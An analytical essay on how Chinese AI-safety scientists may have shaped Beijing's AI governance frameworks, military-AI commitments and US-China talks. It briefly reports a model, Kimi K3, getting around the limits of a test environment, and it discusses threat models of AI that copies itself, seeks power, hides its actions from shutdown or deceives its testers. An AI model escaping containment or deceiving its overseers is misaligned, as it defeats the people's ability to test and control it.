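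Two years later, on 18 October 2023, Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles. It called for keeping AI always under human control, in almost the same words Xue's committee had used. This is good evidence that the committee's language reached the top of the Party. The joint meetings with foreigners could not have been the source, because the first IDAIS statement came thirteen days later. The initiative was also written for foreign governments, and its drafters may have chosen the phrase because it would sound responsible abroad.

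Chinese diplomats were already using such language. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to cooperate on AI risk, quotes the Chinese ambassador to the United Nations in July 2023. He compared AI to "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. Zeng spoke about human extinction at the same Security Council briefing. The scientist and the ambassador may have discussed the subject beforehand, or each may have picked up ideas that were circulating widely after ChatGPT's release.

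In July 2024 the Party leadership's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, adopted a decision with a clause on setting up a system to supervise AI *anquan*, a word that can mean either safety or security. The clause follows passages on food and drug safety, biological hazards and cybersecurity, so Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large public dangers in mind and not just forbidden content, which they dealt with elsewhere. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A provincial official, writing in the *People's Daily*, went further and called for research on controlling general-purpose models.

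The plenum met four months after the scientists presented their red lines in Beijing, so officials could have consulted some of them about the clause. But neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues can say who drafted it, and the leaders did not mention human control. The Party's usual concern with disasters explains this step at least as well as the scientists' warnings do.

The September 2024 text is harder to explain in that way, because nothing in the older language of *anquan* and control would lead an official to write about software that copies itself. TC260, the standards committee that works under the guidance of the internet regulator, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September, with the stated aim of carrying out Xi's initiative. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee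 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The Beijing red lines of that March had also covered AI that copies itself and seeks power.

The drafters must have taken this scenario from research on AI risk, directly or through someone who knew it. Yao, Xue and Zeng had done much to make that research respectable in China, so they may deserve part of the credit. But the committee's members could also have found the ideas in the English papers or in the work of other Chinese scientists, who had been writing about similar risks since 2021.

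The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI cited "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues saw this as a sign that the scientists behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. The Venice statement had indeed called for governments to prepare for AI emergencies. But the plenum had used much the same language about biological hazards nine months earlier, so Party officials did not need scientists to suggest monitoring and early warning. They may simply have added AI to an existing list of serious hazards.

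TC260 expanded its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a declaration of goals and principles. In the second version, the drafters described AI making a sudden leap in intelligence, then acquiring resources and seeking power, and they added preventing loss of control as a governing principle. They also warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), they wanted a wider consensus on dealing with loss of control together.

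A later commentary on the internet regulator's website explained that the new principle was meant to protect human survival. By then, at least some people around the regulator were using "control" in the same sense as Yao and Bengio.

### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. He said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

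In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that Xi's remarks at the conference were his first known reference to loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised the subject at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies generally. At the conference he also distinguished risks that arise inside AI systems from those that follow from their use, which Arcesati thinks could reflect concern about flaws in how companies build models. She was not sure, however, that Xi shared the worries of foreign safety researchers. The day before his remarks, the Party's main theoretical journal had published an essay that used human control in a broader sense, to mean preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

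Much of Xi's wording was already in official use. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle ten months before the speech, and the Politburo had endorsed monitoring and emergency response in April 2025. His speechwriters probably took the language from officials rather than from scientists. If so, the scientists' best chance to influence the speech had come a year or two earlier, when the regulator's experts were deciding what to put in the frameworks.

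Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, offers a different reason for the change. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Once the models approached the frontier, China had more to worry about and more reason to reassure foreign customers. Her account explains why Xi spoke about loss of control in 2026 and not in 2023, when the scientists were already warning about it. It explains less well why officials included self-copying AI in a safety framework in 2024, when Chinese models were still somewhat behind.

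On 14 September 2026, two months after the speech, TC260 released a third framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that models have begun to improve themselves in a self-accelerating way, and that people should watch closely whether this outruns their ability to predict and control it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two participating organisations, a cyberspace research academy and the internet regulator's own technical centre, and mentions other research institutes and companies only as groups. Scientists who share Yao's views could have taken part, but most of the known drafters work for the regulator.

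The drafters also say that promoting AI innovation is their first priority. That same week, other officials were using *anquan* to mean security. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. China's leaders seem to have accepted part of the scientists' account of the danger, but not as a reason to slow down.

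### The Politburo's lecturers and Xi's letter to Yao

A Politburo study session would be an obvious occasion for the leadership to hear the scientists' warnings directly. The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Gao Wen, a Peking University computer scientist who directs a large AI laboratory, lectured at the first. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the second. Yao, Xue and Zhang did not lecture at either.

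In a 2021 paper, Gao and his co-authors argued that if an AI kept improving itself until it far surpassed human intelligence, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" unless people had taken countermeasures. He had lectured the Politburo three years earlier, so the paper was not why the leaders chose him. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, he called AI with general human-level abilities a distant prospect, while Yao argued for urgently shifting research towards safety. Gao, the one with proven access to the Politburo, was therefore less alarmed, at least about the near future, than Yao, who signed the joint statements.

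Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, three months after Yao signed the Beijing red lines. Singer and colleagues note that the letter praised his scientific work, but its timing also suggests that his statements with foreigners had not lost him the leadership's favour. A leader's praise is weak evidence of anything more. Kapitsa lost his institute in 1946, months after Stalin had praised his letters.

### CnAISDA

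The scientists had more success in setting up an organisation. Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety in November 2023, at the British summit that followed the Ditchley Park meeting. According to Singer and colleagues, this prompted a small group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek a counterpart in China. Several of them argued for one at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in reply to the physicist Max Tegmark. Over the following months, organisations hoping to become the national institute appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and some already claimed the role on their websites. That September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

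The government did not choose between the rivals. In February 2025, Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the launch of CnAISDA, a network of existing bodies, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two organisations under the industry ministry. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works mainly on industrial policy and had done little on AI safety. It may be there to represent companies.

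Fu announced the new body, CnAISDA, in Paris and wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which department supported it, but thought it might have been the state planning agency. In mid-2025, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The association does not test AI models itself, though several of its members do.

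Its English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. The programme it presented in Paris also differs between the two languages. In both versions its founders supported a scientific consensus on red lines and mentioned risks to human existence. In English they also proposed to "set early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, an idea from the Venice statement. The Chinese text calls only for early warning, which requires nothing definite of anyone, whereas a threshold would set the point at which a company had to stop and test.

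Supporters can reasonably see CnAISDA as a gain for scientists who had worried about catastrophic risk for years. The scientists campaigned for it, became its public face, and kept it concentrated on catastrophic risk when France and India were setting up institutes with little focus on it. CnAISDA also gave them an official reason to keep talking to foreigners. Sceptics see it as a way for China to join meetings it might otherwise miss. Sheehan had suggested a similar motive for China's signature on the declaration from the British summit, since Chinese officials worry about being shut out when other countries write the rules.

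Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA a significant victory for its founders but think the government backed it mainly to take part in international discussions. That seems right, and it limits how much influence the founders can claim. Ten governments had set up safety institutes by the time of the Paris summit, so China would probably have wanted one of some kind anyway. The scientists more likely influenced what it worked on and who led it. Khrushchev similarly risked little in 1958 when he let Topchiev and Kurchatov arrange meetings with American scientists.

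Since the launch, CnAISDA's members have done much of their visible work under their own names. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host the IDAIS meeting of July 2025. In April 2026 Xue and Zeng joined a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders, in which Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. In May scientists from several countries met for the exchange on which *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann 2026), a report on safety research, is based. The report's steering committee included Yao, Xue, Zhang and the Shanghai laboratory's director. CnAISDA's founders set it up for this kind of work with foreigners. It has not acquired the power to test a Chinese company's model or delay its release.

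### What companies have to do

Chinese companies have turned some foreign ideas into promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to decide in advance which risks would make them act. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later in Paris. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association guided by the industry ministry, then produced a domestic version. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

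Wei Kai, a senior figure in the alliance, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai with his colleague Hu Naying. Both work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry's think tank, so the scientists' views have reached people who help to write standards, but those views have not determined the academy's priorities. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one of the academy's reports gives loss of control a "medium-low priority", below leaks from chatbots, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely to happen soon.

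The rules that bind Chinese AI companies mainly address matters other than the risks scientists have warned about. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the Chinese public but not research or internal tools, according to Compliance Week. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. SAMR and SAC's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets more detailed requirements for developers. The blog post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that the standard already requires thorough filtering of training data and extensive testing before release, but that the purpose is to control models' output.

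The paper concludes that Chinese regulators could enforce tests for dangerous capabilities, as California, New York and the European Union have begun to do, because they have already shown that they can make companies test models. If this is right, China lacks such rules because its leaders have not wanted them enough, and better technical advice alone would not produce them.

Regulators have moved closer to the scientists' concerns on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks and leave final decisions to users. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao sees a general shift that summer from broad principles to detailed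 requirements. Officials also plan technical standards for agents. The proposals described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* deal mostly with data leaks and unauthorised actions, but also include some limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

Regulators would have had to deal with AI agents that delete customers' files even if Yao had never signed a warning. This is a more ordinary problem than an AI that competes with humanity for power, but some of the same safeguards would help with both. The scientists may find it easier to get safeguards against catastrophe by asking for them as part of rules on everyday accidents.

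The table sets several of the scientists' demands beside the position in late 2026.

| Demand | Chinese rules and plans |
|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models | Compulsory for some public services, but not for models in research or internal use |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Compulsory tests mainly cover content; the government plans wider testing and certification |
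| Outside audits | Developers may commission them |
| Red lines and shutdown | Guidelines on blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour |
| A third of AI research spending on safety | No such requirement |

Officials have written most fully about catastrophe in the safety frameworks, but these are guidance. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, argued in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the third framework would still matter because regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That may give it some force. But in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official from the internet regulator's technical centre said that China still had to develop routine professional testing of models' safeguards. Without those tests, regulators cannot measure companies against the framework very well.

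In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot had launched the model during the Shanghai conference, and foreign researchers discovered this behavior only after the launch. The scientists in London had asked for checks before release so that problems like this might be found earlier.

China still regulates AI through many narrow rules, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls "small-incision" legislation. More are coming, including a proposed standard for ranking the risks of AI applications, such as physical and ethical harm, which is described in China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on a broader AI law.

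The most important plan came on 29 June 2026, when the State Council, at a meeting chaired by Li Qiang, called for better rules on testing and certifying AI. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) takes this to mean that the government is preparing to control the release of models. Ten weeks earlier, Yao and Zhang had joined the call in London for tests and delayed releases. They may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, though officials had their own reasons for wanting more control over increasingly powerful models.

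The details will be a better guide to the scientists' influence than the announcement. Scholars helped loosen the draft rules on generative AI in 2023, but companies wanted looser rules too. If Li's ministries now require tests for self-copying and cyberattacks, and block the release of an open-weight model that fails, they will have followed the London group's recommendations at some cost to Chinese companies.

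## Whether Chinese scientists reach decisions on military AI and talks with Washington

Chinese ministries often draft civilian policy, such as rules on testing AI models, with help from outside experts. The Soviet physicists are best known for their work on nuclear tests and missile defence, where the armed forces and the leadership had far more at stake. The closest Chinese parallels are decisions on military AI and on agreements with the United States. Between November 2024 and November 2026, China's leaders affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, opened a new official dialogue on AI with Washington and rejected American calls to slow AI development. Chinese experts discussed AI risks with Americans throughout this period, but it is hard to show that the leaders heard them before deciding.

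### Who takes the decisions

Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so he can settle questions that involve civilian AI, weapons and diplomacy together. Below him, different officials handle each subject. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from the China centre of Asia Society, an American institute, identifies the officials likely to shape his view of AI. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, ranks fifth in the Politburo's Standing Committee. He sits on the Party's national security commission and the commission that oversees the internet regulator, so Asia Society expects the regulator's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly. Ding Xuexiang ranks just below Cai and oversees economic planning and science.

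The armed forces have their own scientists. The Central Military Commission includes a Science and Technology Commission, whose teams look for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen and introduce them to military users. The Science and Technology Commission can send its own assessments of advanced AI to its superiors without consulting professors at Tsinghua. Liu Guozhi, who led it from 2016 to 2021, was also an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which gave him a combination of scientific rank and senior military office that Yao, Xue and Zhang lack. In March 2026, amid a purge of the armed forces, Liu's name was removed from the Academy's list of members, whereas Sakharov kept his rank as a Soviet academician even in exile.

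The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks on AI, but it lacks the rank to direct the armed forces, the security ministries or the state planning agency. It also has few technical experts and relies heavily on outside expertise, including from Xue's institute at Tsinghua. Diplomats probably have more use for the scholars' advice than other officials do, but less power to act on it.

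Some scientists hold government office. Huang Ru, an academician who works on microelectronics, is a vice chair of the state planning agency and reportedly manages the AI side of an office there that deals with semiconductors. It is easier to reach Ding from that position than from a professorship, but the office's job is to secure chips and computing power for China. Asia Society notes that Yao, Zhang, Zeng and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory have no formal authority to negotiate. It finds a similar gap in Washington, where the officials who know most about testing models cannot decide whether a company may release one.

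The Central Military Commission does not publish its discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has asked civilian scientists about AI weapons. Zhu Guangya could get the commission's clearance for talks with Americans, but he ran the nuclear weapons programme and already dealt with the people whose permission he needed.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

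The commitment requires only that a person make the final decision. A government can comply while software detects an incoming attack, judges how serious it is and recommends a response. A leader with only a few minutes to act might do little more than accept the recommendation. Neither country can easily check the other's compliance, because no instrument can monitor software inside a command system from a distance the way seismometers could monitor nuclear tests.

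Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution had held unofficial talks on AI and security for several years before Lima. Fu had been a vice minister in the Foreign Ministry, which led the Chinese side when the two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania, and Asia Society writes that technical expertise was sorely lacking in Geneva. The officials therefore had good reason to use what Fu and her colleagues had learned from the Americans.

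So the unofficial talks could have influenced the statement. It is not known whether the participants proposed the wording that Biden and Xi adopted, or whether negotiators on either side took it from them. Without a negotiator's account or a dated draft showing this, the shared subject is only weak evidence that Fu's talks influenced it.

Beijing could also have taken the idea of keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions from the American government. The United States made that commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar one. Soviet leaders could likewise have taken the idea of limiting missile defence from an American official, who put the case to the Soviet ambassador shortly before scientists discussed it at Udaipur.

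Xi also seems to have given up very little. He chairs the commission that commands China's nuclear forces, and a leader who wants firm control of the armed forces has no obvious reason to let a computer decide when to use them. His generals may have wanted more automation than the statement allows, but no such dispute has come to light. By contrast, the Soviet Defence Ministry openly opposed Velikhov's seismometers, which is why his advice looks decisive. Fu may have helped Chinese diplomats understand the American proposal, but the evidence does not support a larger claim about her influence.

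### The dialogue and the incident channel

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to a new round of government talks on AI. Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first made no similar announcement. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that two months later the governments had still announced few details. Chow also quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, who argued that talking would help Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials could take remarks like hers as a reason to keep their best-informed scientists out of the talks.

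The two sides next discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end and names no Chinese participant except He. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

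He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo and manages trade negotiations with the United States. Having him lead the talks makes sense if the two governments see AI largely as a matter of chips, companies and markets, and it suggests that neither the armed forces nor the scientists were in charge of them. Asia Society had said it would watch for Zeng Yi in the Chinese team as a sign of Beijing's approach. But a news report of a few sentences leaves out most of a delegation, and a scientist could have briefed He beforehand without travelling to New York.

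Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents earlier in the week that Trump and Xi met in Washington. The leaders were therefore approving something officials had already prepared. Scientists who wanted to change it would have had to reach those officials over the summer.

Afterwards the governments published almost identical accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for SI incidents. China's State Council used the same terms, except that it wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported that the next round would be in November. The table compares what each government made public at the three summits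 of 2026.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No parallel statement at first | New government talks on AI | Who would take part and what they would discuss |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | The same | Who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert |
| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | A short record that gives little further detail | Which military decisions, and how either side would check |

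On 17 November, two months after He and Bessent met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would run the channel. The threshold for an alert matters a great deal. Reporting cyberattacks would serve aims both governments already have. If China also had to report that one of its models had copied itself or escaped from a test, it would be admitting to its main rival that a Chinese company's product was faulty. The scientists who signed the red lines of 2024 have thought about such cases more than most trade officials have, so they could help define the threshold.

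Bessent's plans for the dialogue also overlap with what the scientists have asked for. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". In April, Yao and Zhang had signed a call for tests and delayed releases. But an American executive order of June 2026 had already invited companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release, and China's State Council announced its own testing plans the same month. Testing could therefore have reached the agenda through either government without the scientists' help.

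Asia Society's briefing argues that leaders can endorse a dialogue, but without agencies that can test models and define dangerous capabilities, they get "a channel, not a process". That need for expertise gives the scientists a better chance of influence than the agenda does. Evangelista thought the hard part in a centralised state was reaching the leader. Here the leader has already agreed, and what is missing is mostly technical. Velikhov's seismometers met a similar technical need in 1986.

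Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot assess a model's safety properly without access to it. Officials in Washington can easily interpret that as a request for American technology, particularly while they accuse Chinese companies of copying American models. This complicates any effort in Beijing to repeat the Soviet cooperation on seismic monitoring, because a thorough test of an advanced model could teach the tester how to build a better one, while a seismometer gave Americans very little information beyond the Soviet explosions it detected.

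### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing at least two different commitments. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human.

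The broader wording would bar a drone from choosing a target without a person's involvement, while the narrower one would let a commander approve an offensive and then leave thousands of targeting choices to software. Both countries' armed forces would find the narrower commitment much easier to accept. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean that a person makes the decision, approves it or merely can stop it.

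China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). A week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, and leaders sometimes settle a principle before officials write it down. But as treasury secretary he had an interest in presenting the trip as a success, and he called the Shenzhen understanding one of its major achievements. Without a more detailed Chinese text, there is no definite decision to compare with a scientist's advice. It is too early to say whether the scientists had any part in the understanding.

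### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require China's cooperation. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded on 14 September. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim 2026) calls his response a sharp rebuke. Chinese state media called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

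In the same essay, by Lim's account, Amodei presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. Chinese officials had little reason to welcome his proposal to limit their companies, since it came from an American competitor who saw their political system as part of the danger. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, as saying that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms because it regarded AI as a core part of its sovereignty.

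Trump didn't want to slow down either. Before Xi's visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Even if Yao had persuaded Xi to consider a joint slowdown, Xi would have had no partner in Washington. Gorbachev had halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally, but a Chinese leader who slowed AI alone would give up far more.

The proposal Beijing rejected also differed from what the Chinese signatories had endorsed at IDAIS. Their red lines, and the tests and delays that Yao and Zhang called for in London, would slow particular models at particular points. A government could accept them without agreeing to hold back the whole industry. Guo's rebuke is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has rejected the scientists' advice, though it suggests they will struggle to get a hearing for any proposal that sounds like Amodei's.

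Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI the same weekend. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, calls it an unusually comprehensive public account of AI risk from China's security services. Chen listed six kinds of risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to deepen social divisions, and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader might spread fast enough to cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

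Chen and Yao both think AI is dangerous, but their concerns call for different remedies. Chen mainly worries that people might use AI against the Party, a risk that more surveillance and more domestic technology could reduce. Yao worries about systems that nobody, including the Party, can control. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times story, describes a simple hypothetical response to a rogue AI, in which Beijing would shut it down, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. An official who believes that would work has little reason to delay a useful model. Yao's case depends on persuading such officials that an advanced system might copy itself elsewhere or hide what it was doing before anyone tried to shut it down.

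Some Party writers have moved closer to Yao's view. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

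Chinese experts also continued to discuss a slowdown with Americans. In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, visited OpenAI in San Francisco. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*, reports that its leaders talked about coordinating international efforts to slow development of the most powerful systems, and that American researchers asked whether China might slow down if the United States did. The authorities had evidently not forbidden the subject, which is a useful freedom, but nothing indicates that Concordia spoke for anyone in the leadership or that officials asked for its conclusions.

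### Are the scientists outweighed, or early?

Lee, who writes for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition, argues that Chinese experts on catastrophic AI risk appear to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator want control over information and social order. The planning agency and the industry ministry want companies and households to adopt AI quickly, with a target of more than 90 per cent use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2030. There is little evidence in public military doctrine that anyone is pressing for restraint, and the 2019 defence white paper made "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, a formal objective.

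Lee is probably right about the balance of power. Security officials can stop a product and industrial planners can fund one, while CnAISDA's founders can do neither. But Lee infers the scientists' weakness mainly from the bodies' powers and published priorities, and does not trace a decision in which the leadership heard both sides and chose against the scientists. Lee also acknowledges that the groups overlap. The internet regulator supervises the standards committee that wrote about loss of control, so a scientist's idea can reach senior officials as part of a security agency's own work, though it may no longer be credited to the scientist.

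Supporters of track II talks can also reply that influence takes time. Participants prepare language and work out problems while governments are uninterested, and officials use the results when they need them. Participants in the 1967 Moscow meeting anticipated the ABM Treaty's equal numbers of interceptors, and Xue's committee wrote about human control two years before Xi did. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that a Brookings discussion in October 2026 covered practical ways to run the new official dialogue, so unofficial experts were still working on questions the governments had left open.

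The reply is plausible, but it can excuse almost any lack of results. Supporters can say the talks prepared the way if a government later adopts a proposal, and that it is too soon to judge if the government does not. The reply is most convincing when a government adopts detailed language that its officials would not have come up with themselves. The phrase "human control" and the idea of equal numbers of interceptors are too obvious to be much evidence that the talks had an influence.

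Chan (2026) gives a different reason for patience in *How China became climate-pilled*. He argues that Chinese policymakers came to take climate change seriously as a problem of their own, and that AI safety must likewise look to them like a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. If so, the joint statements could hurt the scientists' case in China by associating their warnings with Americans who want to slow the country down, even though a Chinese co-signature makes a warning more credible abroad. A report on accidents with Chinese models, written only for Chinese officials, might achieve more.

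### What would count as evidence

The most useful document on the Lima statement would be a paper from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, dated before November 2024, that proposed the commitment in similar words and went to the Foreign Ministry or Xi's office. Testimony from a negotiator who used the paper would show that it reached the people responsible for the statement. To show that the paper influenced the decision, historians would also need evidence that Xi's advisers had been inclined to refuse the commitment or that the armed forces had objected to it.

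The dialogue may produce evidence sooner. If the governments publish criteria for incident alerts, researchers can compare them with the scientists' red lines. Criteria limited to cyberattacks would be weak evidence of the scientists' influence, since both governments wanted those anyway. It would suggest that experts on AI risk had influence if the criteria also covered models copying themselves or deceiving their testers, especially if the Commerce Ministry or Chinese companies had resisted including them. Putting Zeng or Xue in the Chinese delegation would prove access, though Shchukin's presence at the 1967 meeting shows that a delegate may be there mostly to listen for the military.

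The test of civilian scientists' influence on military AI would be whether the Central Military Commission barred a use that the armed forces wanted after the scientists had advised against it. China is unlikely to publish such an order or the advice behind it, so outsiders may have to look for less direct signs. Examples include a precise Chinese definition of human involvement that replaces Bessent's loose one, or a military official explaining a limit in terms that Chinese scientists had used first.
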